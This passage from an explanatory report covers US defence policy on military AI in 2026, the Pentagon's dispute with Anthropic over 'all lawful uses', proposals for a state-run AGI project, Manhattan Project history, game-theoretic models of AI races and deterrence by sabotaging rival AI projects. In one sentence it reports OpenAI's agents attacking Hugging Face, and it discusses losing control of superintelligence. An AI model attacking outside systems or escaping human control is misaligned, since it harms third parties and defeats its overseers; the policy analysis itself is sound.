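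The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Using AI in a fully autonomous weapon can therefore be lawful, which is why the phrase "all lawful uses" did not reassure Anthropic.

By early December there was no public sign of the revised directive. The department may have missed the deadline or finished the text without releasing it. Crowell & Moring thought the update could radically change American policy, while Small Wars Journal expected looser rules for less risky systems and continued human control over lethal ones. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them, and notes that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

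In April the department approved a new doctrine on choosing targets, which it has not published. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the doctrine foresees a move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also states that future wars may require completely autonomous systems, but acknowledges serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always involved in critical decisions. In October Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

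If a contract allows any use that law and policy permit, the Pentagon can change what the contract allows by rewriting the directive, which it can do without asking Congress. OpenAI says its agreement avoids this by referring to the rules as they stood when it signed. A company without such a clause would be agreeing in advance to policy changes it has not seen.

### Lawful use and the right to refuse

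The government's position rests on three premises:

1. Laws passed by elected representatives determine what the armed forces may do.
2. Elected leaders and the officers under them answer for the use of force, and a company's executives do not.
3. A supplier that can rule out a lawful use has a veto over military operations.

On this view, a military supplier should therefore accept every lawful use. The second premise is the strongest. Few people would want a manufacturer to decide which enemy a missile may hit, and a company with worse motives than Anthropic's would have the same right to refuse.

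The first premise is weaker where the law has not caught up with the technology. An agency may lawfully hold scattered records about millions of people that it never had the staff to combine, and a model could combine them. The executive also makes the first judgement about what is lawful, often in secret. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the dispute did not settle whether the developer, the executive, the courts or Congress should set the limits.

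The third premise is true only if the customer can't switch to another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many others. A limit that a company states before signing a contract is different from one it imposes in the middle of an operation. Amodei said Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. But if one company's model is much better than the others, its refusal could deny the armed forces an important ability.

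Anthropic's position also has three premises:

1. The developer knows better than its customers how its model fails.
2. Some uses are beyond what the model can do safely, or are wrong even if it does them well.
3. A private company may decline to sell its product for such uses.

The third premise is less controversial than the public quarrel suggests, since Hegseth's department was free to buy from another supplier and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help it switch. The second premise combines two kinds of objection. "Claude is not reliable enough for this weapon" is a claim about the product, which tests could refute and a better model might make obsolete. "Mass surveillance is wrong" is a moral claim, and a better model would only make the surveillance more effective.

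A developer's knowledge of its model strongly supports an objection that the model is too unreliable for a military use. The same knowledge gives the company no special authority on surveillance, where its objection depends on the law being inadequate and on its freedom to choose its customers. That freedom justifies refusing a contract, but not a hidden restriction that a soldier discovers in combat.

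### Ways to share control

Congress could settle the question of surveillance for every supplier at once. Nguyen wants it to put the revised weapons rules and the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into defence and intelligence legislation. The defence act for 2025 set a narrow precedent by making it American policy that AI should not weaken human control over the use of nuclear weapons. But repeating the ban on *unlawful* surveillance would not meet Anthropic's objection, which is about monitoring that may be legal now. Congress would have to decide, for example, whether an agency may buy people's location records and have a model turn them into personal profiles without a warrant. Horowitz notes growing concern that parts of the administration might not feel bound by such rules.

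Using several suppliers, as NSPM-11 requires, mainly helps ensure that the military always has working AI. If one company withdraws or its model fails, another can take over, though not immediately. The Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. Having several suppliers does less to ensure that AI never acts as it shouldn't, because each model has its own faults and needs its own tests. Competition also weakens the bargaining position of any developer that insists on limits, since the department can turn to whichever company asks for the fewest. If all the leading developers insisted on the same limit, having eight suppliers would not help the department avoid it.

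A copy of the model under government control would protect an agency from suddenly losing access. But the copy would fall behind new models within months, and the agency would need another version from the same company, with whatever restrictions the company had trained into it. The agency could retrain the copy to remove unwanted refusals. But CNAS warns that attempts to train out bad behaviour can backfire, so a clumsy attempt might also damage the training that keeps a model from acting without orders. The developer could no longer notice misuse, and thieves would have one more copy to target.

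For weapons, a contract could forbid a particular autonomous use until independent testers find that the model meets a standard of reliability agreed by both sides, rather than ban that use permanently. The test range ordered in NSPM-11 would suit these tests. The testers would need to jam communications, feed the model false information and change the mission without warning, because a model that succeeds only under familiar conditions would be least dependable in combat.

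## Proposals for a state-run AI project

A government that buys AI from companies depends on them to build the next model, even if it wins every dispute with them. Some writers and politicians therefore want the state to direct the development of the most powerful AI, or own it. Many of them cite the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can match people at nearly all intellectual work.

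### From contract to ownership

The state can take control by degrees, and the forms in the table can overlap.

| Form | What the state can do | Who owns the models | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with conditions | Set terms, or buy elsewhere | The company | The Pentagon's agreements with AI suppliers |
| Shareholding | Share in profits and, with voting shares, influence decisions | The company, which the state partly owns | The US government's 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel |
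| Compulsory order | Make a company supply the state first | The company | The threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic |
| Public-private consortium | Direct a joint effort by several companies | Depends on the agreement | A merger of the leading American laboratories under government direction |
| State ownership | Decide what to build and who may use it | The state | American nuclear weapons |

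Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can require companies to accept government contracts and fill them ahead of other orders. Contracts rated DX come before those rated DO, and both come before ordinary business, so a government project could get chips before other customers without the state owning a factory. It is much less clear whether the president could use the act to force a developer to retrain a model and remove its limits, because that means making a new product rather than delivering an existing one sooner. Fortune called Hegseth's threat against Anthropic "a sort of soft nationalization", according to SoylentNews, but he did not carry it out, so no court has ruled on the question.

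The act once let the president requisition property too, but that power lapsed in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it. A president who wanted to take over an AI company in peacetime would probably need a new law, and the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners.

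In 2026, politicians in Washington talked more about government ownership of shares in AI companies. Officials held early discussions with AI companies about voluntarily giving the government some of their stock, and Trump said he would look into it, according to Dolan's June Reuters column, *Automatic for the people?* OpenAI had reportedly discussed a 5% stake (Kalash, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to make the largest AI companies hand over half their stock, with voting rights and equal representation on their boards (PYMNTS, *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*). India has considered taking a small stake in Sarvam AI, a publicly supported developer.

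These plans mainly aim to share AI's profits with the public. A small non-voting stake would give the state no say over safety, and it could weaken oversight, because a government that profits from a company's sales loses money when it holds back a model. Sanders's plan would give the state real influence, but a licensing law would do the same without requiring state ownership.

### The main proposals

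Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for a state project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. In the fourth part, *The Project*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He presented this mainly as a forecast, though he also called the project the only sane option.

Aschenbrenner expected the leading developers and cloud companies to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with the government that would be "functionally a project of the national security state". He did not think the military had to take over the laboratories. The venture's relationship with the Defense Department might resemble Boeing's. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the Senate might confirm the project's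 leaders. Companies would develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed.

In its annual report of 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations, the first of which was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as MeriTalk reported. The commission defined AGI as systems that equal or surpass people in every cognitive domain and "would usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". It recommended long-term contracts with leading AI companies and a DX rating for the things they need, according to *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems* (Rinko, 2024).

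Despite its name, this programme would be near the contract end of the range. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed it, told Axios (2025) that it would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government, which did not address whether anyone could control it.

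*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports on a year of research into how to set up and secure a national project. It says Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory, a claim outsiders can't verify, and acknowledges that a state project would not be easy to secure either.

In March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said in a question session that it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that this was unlikely on the current trajectory (Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*). Katherine Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said in the same session that the company's contracts would not oblige it to give the Pentagon an AGI.

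The argument does not follow party lines. Writing from the left, Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). Adam Thierer, who favours free markets, replied to earlier such calls in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He pointed out that people have demanded central control during every major technological revolution, always in the name of safety, jobs or shared wealth. That history is a reason to be suspicious of these calls, but it does not refute them, since the government took control of nuclear weapons and few people now think it should have left them to private firms.

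### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but the mission's purpose is to apply AI to science. The Energy Department carries it out, and the president's science adviser provides general leadership.

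The department is to build a shared platform from its supercomputers, federal scientific data and robotic laboratories. Researchers will use it to train models for particular sciences and to have AI agents propose and run experiments on problems such as nuclear fusion, critical materials and biotechnology. The order gave the department 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to demonstrate a first working version on at least one problem. Companies take part through research agreements, with rules on who owns the resulting inventions. The order does not transfer any company or its general-purpose models to the state.

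In July 2026 the department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations 4, according to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), which puts the federal commitment at more than $5 billion. In the table's terms, the programme is mostly a set of contracts with conditions, on top of computers and laboratories that the state already owned. With so many separate grants, it has little in common with a single secret effort to build one weapon. It could still matter later, because a government that wanted to train its own frontier model would need the same computers, data and partnerships.

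The Super Intelligence Force's task is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), so it is not a state AI project either.

### Would one project be better than several?

The case for merging the leading developers into one project has three premises: a single project would be easier to protect from spies, it would end the competition that gives companies a reason to neglect safety, and it would leave the most important decisions to people who can be held accountable. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined all three in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They thought it very unclear whether centralisation would do more good than harm, but tentatively guessed that it would do more harm.

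They accept that a single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them. But it would also be a more attractive target, so foreign services would attack it harder and sooner. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three laboratories has a 10% chance of having its best model stolen in a given year, and that the risks are independent. The chance that at least one loses its model is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A single project would be safer as long as its own risk stayed below 27%, even if attackers tried much harder. But if government help cut each laboratory's risk to 3%, the combined risk would fall to about 9%, and a single project would be safer only if its risk were lower than that.

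The dispute is largely about how many laboratories the government can secure. Critics of the paper argue that every extra project adds people who might leak secrets or spy. One reply is that a merged project might employ just as many people, and that the government could probably bring two to five laboratories up to RAND's security level 4, perhaps even level 5. Nobody has yet shown that it can secure even one laboratory to that standard. Hadshar and Davidson think centralisation would mostly protect models from less capable thieves, because China would have the means to break into a centralised project and an even stronger motive to do so.

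A merger would reduce competition between American companies. Aschenbrenner wanted this because a leading project may need to use some of its lead to work on safety, and no company can safely slow down alone. Hadshar and Davidson answer that regulation could have a similar effect, and that competition also helps safety when companies expose each other's failures or publish research to look more responsible. They admit that good regulation may be too difficult. So far, that seems to be the case in the United States, where the accord that the companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary and no federal law makes them slow down.

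Another argument for a merger is that the more projects there are, the more likely it is that one of them builds an AI system that nobody can control. However, each powerful system adds to this risk even if one organisation builds them all, and a single large project could train dozens. A merger would reduce the risk only if the project's leaders were more careful than the companies they replaced.

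That is far from certain, because supporters want the project for different reasons. The commission wanted a programme "dedicated to racing", while people worried about safety hope that a project without domestic rivals could go slowly. Some critics of Hadshar and Davidson think that a merger would slow research a great deal through bureaucracy and lost innovation, which would suit the second group but defeat the first group's purpose. The effect on safety also depends on rival states, since a larger lead helps only if they don't speed up too.

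Aschenbrenner bases his argument about accountability on experience. He argues that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American state for more than two centuries, while the special governing structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He apparently meant OpenAI's board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. He is right that voters have no say over who runs a private laboratory.

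But government control may only move a decision from one person to another. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares the head of an AI company who decides to release a model with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. She notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, and that some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. Hadshar and Davidson add that a merger would remove the competitors best placed to notice misconduct. They guess that centralisation would be a bad idea, mainly because a small group could use a single project to seize power. Rules could limit such a project, but its leaders might ignore them once they were strong enough.

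Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion depends partly on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from AI systems with the wrong goals is below 10%. Many researchers would dispute that estimate, and someone who thinks the chance is much higher has more reason to accept a concentration of power in exchange for less competition.

Some proposals fall between the two extremes. A central project could do only the basic training and safety testing, then share models slightly behind its best with companies that adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. The second plan would address most of the worry about competition without a merger, but it would require a law that American officials have so far declined to seek.

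Finally, Aschenbrenner argues that a state project is inevitable and should therefore begin early. Hadshar and Davidson agree that an early start would be better if the project were inevitable, but they deny that it is. Rising costs favour fewer developers, but not necessarily just one. For example, if a model costs $100 billion to train and could earn $250 billion, two companies that split the revenue would each cover their costs, though competition would probably lower prices and shrink the margin. By early December 2026, the US government had tested models, restricted exports and threatened compulsion, but the leading laboratories were still separate companies. This fits the view that governments can become deeply involved without merging the laboratories, but the date Aschenbrenner predicted for a state project has not yet arrived.

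A project could also belong to several countries. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty, though its author does not plan to develop the idea further. Aschenbrenner wanted a coalition of democracies, partly because allies would check American power. He cited the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it without each other's consent.

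### Who should own the atom

The Manhattan Project is weak evidence that secret state projects are accountable. Most of Congress did not know what it was paying for, and Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this problem, which is why he suggests confirmation by the Senate. After the war, the United States argued publicly for almost a year before deciding who should control atomic energy.

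In October 1945, two members of Congress, Andrew May and Edwin Johnson, introduced a bill that War Department lawyers had drafted. It would have created a part-time commission of nine members and a powerful full-time administrator. Serving military officers could have held any of these posts. The bill also set severe penalties for revealing secrets. The House Military Affairs Committee held one day of hearings on the bill, then added a second after scientists protested.

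Robert Oppenheimer and other senior physicists supported the bill at first, but many of the project's younger scientists feared permanent military control of research. They formed associations and lobbied in Washington, winning over enough politicians that Truman withdrew his support. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill with a full-time commission of five civilians and almost no role for the armed forces.

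News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946 and helped those who wanted a larger military role. Senators amended the McMahon bill to add a committee of officers who could review the Atomic Energy Commission's work on weapons and appeal against its decisions. Truman signed the bill on 1 August 1946, and the commission took over from the Army at the start of 1947. It owned the factories, the enriched uranium and plutonium, and at first even the finished bombs.

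The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 used specific rules to hold the Atomic Energy Commission accountable. The Senate had to confirm the commissioners, and a new joint committee of Congress had a legal right to full and current information about their work. But even under civilian control, the commission was a secretive monopoly that built thousands of weapons. The act also ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, despite a wartime agreement that few members of Congress knew about. Allies who joined an American AI project would therefore have reason to want a treaty approved by the Senate instead of a secret promise.

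Congress decided who would own the atomic bomb after it had been built, when the war was over and no other country had one. People who expect AI to improve very quickly doubt there will be a similar pause, which is a good argument for writing the rules for a state project before it starts.

### Spies at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project posted armed guards, censored mail, vetted staff and strictly limited what each worker could know, but Soviet intelligence still obtained its most important design. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, a physicist who was 19 when he began spying, and David Greenglass, an Army machinist, also passed on information.

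On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb. The CIA had thought the most likely date was mid-1953. The historian David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information, which means that espionage saved them two or three years.

Supporters of a single AI project can point out that the Manhattan Project's security worked against Germany, the enemy the Army worried about most, which is not known to have learned anything useful. The spies worked for a wartime ally and acted largely out of conviction, so ordinary background checks had little chance of finding them. Oppenheimer had also insisted on open discussion among the scientists at Los Alamos because he thought they would otherwise solve problems too slowly. An AI project would face the same choice between restricting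 what its researchers can share and letting them work faster.

A similar theft would probably do more harm today. Soviet engineers had a good description of the bomb in 1945, but needed four years to find uranium, build a reactor and make enough plutonium. A thief with a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. But nobody could memorize the weights, as Fuchs could the principles of a bomb.

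### Private money and foreign chips

The comparison with the Manhattan Project is weakest on money. The state began the bomb project, paid for it and was its only customer, as Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* stresses. Kuiken was right that industry did much of the work, but companies such as DuPont built and ran plants that the government owned, and DuPont's agreed profit was one dollar. AI companies, by contrast, own their data centres and models. They began with money from cash-rich technology firms and increasingly rely on Wall Street, as the economic historian Adam Tooze observes in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*.

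Aschenbrenner puts the cost of the Manhattan and Apollo projects at 0.4% of national income each in their most expensive year, or about $100 billion today. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that investors have committed roughly that much each year to Stargate, a single group of data centres for OpenAI. A shortage of money is therefore a poor reason for the state to step in. A stronger reason would be that private investors want the wrong things, such as an early release, but public money attracts commercial interests too. Tooze recalls that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on the nuclear arms race up to 1996, and that the contractors who received much of it worked hard to keep Washington on alert.

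The government could also control bomb materials more easily than chips. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, tried to buy up most of the uranium in the non-communist world. American companies design the leading AI chips, but factories in Taiwan make most of them, using machines from the Netherlands. A DX rating under the Defense Production Act could give an American project priority over a domestic supplier's other customers, but the Act does not bind a factory in Taiwan.

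Revenue is a harder problem. Hundreds of millions of people use the companies' models, and their payments help fund the next ones. If a state project kept its best model secret, taxpayers would have to replace that income for as long as the project lasted. If it kept selling access, it would remain under much of the commercial pressure that a merger was meant to remove, and foreign rivals could use that access to distil the model every day.

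## Whether security framing drives states to race

Supporters of a state AI project usually justify it by pointing to China, and Chinese officials can likewise point to the United States. If each government speeds up AI development because it expects the other to, treating AI as a security matter may create some of the danger it is supposed to reduce.

### The security dilemma

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz described what he called the security dilemma. A state that arms only to protect itself makes its neighbours less secure, because they can't be sure what the weapons are for. The neighbours arm in response, and the first state ends up spending more without being any safer. This can happen even if nobody wants a war.

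Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma is most severe when attack is easier than defence and defensive weapons look the same as offensive ones. A border fort doesn't threaten neighbours, because it can't invade anyone. But a model that finds software flaws can help a state repair its own networks or break into foreign ones, and other states can't tell which it intends. AI-enabled hacking is therefore close to Jervis's worst case, unless defenders gain more from the models than attackers do.

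Some argue that when leaders describe AI as decisive for national security, rival states fear falling behind, so they test less and release systems sooner. On this view, the resulting race raises the risk of a disaster that would harm everyone.

American policy offers good evidence that fear of a rival weakens precautions. Examples include the shortened review period in Executive Order 14409 and Hegseth's willingness to accept imperfect alignment for speed. It is harder to show that security language causes the fear. A government might race because it believes AI will be decisive, whatever anyone says in public, and companies would compete for customers anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites the resignation of several prominent safety researchers in 2024 as evidence that developers were trading safety for speed, but those researchers objected to commercial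 deadlines. Security framing has probably intensified a race that began for other reasons.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain why haste is dangerous. A developer has a safety range, meaning the level of capability it can handle safely, and a capability frontier, the level it has reached. When the frontier is about to pass the safety range, the developer has to hold back until safety research catches up. A race makes it harder to hold back. It also gives researchers less time to study each generation of models before the next one arrives, so they know less about safety at every level of capability. The argument would be weaker if AI systems did much of the safety research, since that research might then speed up along with capabilities.

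### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the argument mathematically. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

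Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Security framing plausibly raises e, because a leader who expects a rival to use AI for conquest has little reason to prefer that rival's success to a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than losing, because the team gets s instead of s(1 − e). But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. It stops cutting when the gain, εse/μ, equals the cost, ε/n. The equilibrium level of safety, at which no team gains by changing its choice, is therefore

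s = μ/(ne),

up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. At a safety level of 0.8, a team that cut safety by 0.01 would gain 0.008 and lose 0.005, so both teams would keep cutting until the gain had also fallen to 0.005. An enmity of 0.5 is the highest level at which both teams choose full safety and the risk is zero, because the gain from a first small cut is no larger than the loss. At an enmity of 0.6, the risk is 17%.

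When μ is high, skill matters more than recklessness and the race is safer. Armstrong and colleagues think that people can do little about μ except favour lines of research in which risk-taking brings little advantage. Governments have more influence over enmity and the number of teams. The formula multiplies the two, so four teams with an enmity of 0.5 face the same 50% risk as two teams with an enmity of 1. A state-run project that merged the American developers would reduce the number of teams, but if it frightened China enough, the rise in enmity could cancel the benefit.

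### When teams know more

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. The table applies their formulas with μ = 1.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams, full enmity | Two teams, half enmity | Five teams, full enmity | Five teams, half enmity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
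| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Every team knows all of them | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

In every column, the race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning. When everyone's capability is known, the strongest team always wins, but it chooses a safety level equal only to its lead over the second team divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 and faces an 80% chance of disaster.

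This result is awkward for intelligence agencies because NSPM-11 makes foreign AI a collection priority. In the model, an agency that reports a rival close behind gives its own side a reason to drop precautions. But governments can't choose complete ignorance, because developers advertise their test results and sell access to their models. The realistic comparison is therefore between the last two rows of the table, where knowing about rivals makes no difference at full enmity and reduces the risk at half enmity. This knowledge can still increase the risk when enmity is high and capability matters more. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if everyone knows everything.

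The model also leaves out two problems that intelligence agencies can help with. Its teams may not know how capable their rivals are, but they never hold false beliefs about it, whereas a real government can believe that a weak rival is far ahead. The teams also can't learn whether a rival is taking precautions or keeping a promise, because the only information they get about one another concerns capability. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of the trust needed for an agreement.

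### The missile gap

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is the best-known test of whether intelligence calms an arms race. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, many Americans feared that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. In 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 by the early 1960s. Analysts had little hard evidence, and the Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, tended to give the highest figures. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. President Eisenhower doubted that it existed, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes, but he was unwilling to reveal secret evidence to make his case.

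American spy satellites began to return film in August 1960. By September 1961, the intelligence agencies had reduced their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably about four, and the United States had far more.

Better intelligence had corrected a false alarm, but it didn't end the arms race. The Kennedy administration then built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described how far ahead the United States was. The next year Nikita Khrushchev secretly sent missiles to Cuba, and historians often count the exposed Soviet weakness among his motives. Khrushchev behaved rather like the weak team in the model, which takes more risks once it knows it is behind.

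False alarms about AI are easier to check, because testers can download an open-weight Chinese model and measure its abilities. Tests by UK AISI and CAISI, for example, gave good reason to doubt that GLM-5.2 equalled Mythos. An agency can't test a secret model this way or judge its abilities from satellite photos, so it would need a human source, intercepted messages or stolen files.

Intelligence can also make an agreement possible by letting each side check that the other is complying. In the arms control agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification", which mainly meant spy satellites. These let each side count the other's missile silos without sending inspectors.

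Data centres are visible from space, and their power supply gives a rough idea of how many chips they hold. But the same building can be used to train a new model one month and to answer customers' questions the next. A limit on chips would therefore be easier to verify than a promise to test models carefully, which might require inspectors to read training records. Those records could also reveal the developer's methods, so each side would have good reason to suspect the other's inspectors of spying.

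### Is coming second the greater danger?

Jay Clayton rejects the idea that racing is the main problem. "Not being first increases the identified and unidentified risks, particularly from our adversaries," he said in October (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task*, 2026). He added that being first would leave the United States better placed to deal with those risks. Trump was blunter in November, saying "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026).

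In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Scott Bessent argued that American laboratories have to stay ahead because their models are the best defence against cyber attacks that use Chinese ones. This is plausible for hacking, since whoever has the better model can find and repair flaws first, and Mythos gave American defenders that kind of head start.

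Clayton's argument is much weaker if the danger comes from the leader's own AI. OpenAI was among the leading developers when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and its position did not prevent the attack. Clayton also leaves out how a rival is likely to respond. If an American effort to stay first leads China to speed up its own development, the United States may keep its lead and still face more danger than before.

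In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. A state would race because it believed that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that other states understood this. If so, a rival that was about to lose would have strong reason to attack before the leader finished. A system powerful enough to defeat a major state would also be very hard for its makers to control, especially if they had hurried. And if they did control it, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's courts and voters as well as its enemies.

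A supporter of racing can avoid this conclusion by claiming only that AI will bring a large but not decisive advantage. A rival then has less reason to start a war over it. But coming second is also less disastrous, so states have less reason to take big risks to avoid it.

Katzke and Futerman think the United States and China face a "trust dilemma", in which each would prefer joint restraint to a race but will race if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Reliable monitoring by intelligence agencies might be enough to solve a trust dilemma, because it would assure each side that the other was holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state that could see its rival holding back would still be tempted to race, so an agreement would need penalties as well.

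Game theorists have reached different conclusions about which situation applies. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) responds to Dario Amodei's call in September 2026 to slow AI development so that safety work could catch up. It models two firms that can each choose any speed from a complete pause to the maximum. In the model, the danger grows as the leading firm moves further beyond what safety research can handle. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and restraint are both stable, so each firm does whatever it expects the other to do. Restraint is more likely if safety research advances faster, if the danger is greater, or if the firms care more about the future. But even very fast safety research does not rule out a race.

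*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* presents a more pessimistic model, in which rivals can end up racing however large the catastrophe would be. A state that expects its rival to deploy a dangerous system anyway can't avoid the catastrophe by waiting, so the size of the danger no longer affects its choice. On this view, warning both governments about the danger would not stop them unless each also believed the other would match its restraint.

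Security framing matters most in the first model, where the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. When leaders talk officially of winning and dominance, they give the other side a reason to expect a race, even if they say in private that they would accept a slower pace.

A deal between two governments might also leave out AI programmes in other countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. If any of these programmes could build a dangerous system, everyone's safety would depend on the least cautious one. For now, few of them can afford the chips for a frontier model, so an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the immediate danger.

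### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed another way to restrain a race. They expect states to threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to gain dominance through AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed.

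A state that wanted to stop a rival's project could start with spying and secret sabotage, such as tampering with a training run. It could then move to open cyber attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to missile strikes. If both sides knew that a bid for dominance would probably fail in this way, neither would have much reason to try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing threats states can already make and are not recommending attacks. They want governments to make the threats predictable, and contrast their approach with earlier calls for one country to seize a monopoly on superintelligence.

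Analysts at RAND and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligence, have questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. A nuclear power can wait for an attack and still retaliate from its submarines, but a state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, because afterwards it may be too late. This would reward striking first in a crisis.

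Both sides would also need to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. A training run might produce either a better chatbot or a system that automates AI research, and its owner may not know which until the run finishes. A government with poor intelligence about a rival's projects could miss a dangerous one or attack a harmless one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that deterrence becomes unstable if missile strikes are the only option left. Developers could create that situation by protecting their laboratories well. Security level 5 is meant to stop the hackers and insiders who would carry out quiet sabotage, so a country that reached it would leave its rivals with only the most dangerous kinds of attack. Governments may have to choose between excellent protection and stable deterrence, or find another way to reassure each other.

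Deterrence would also do nothing to make a country's own systems safe. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people.

### The US-China dialogue

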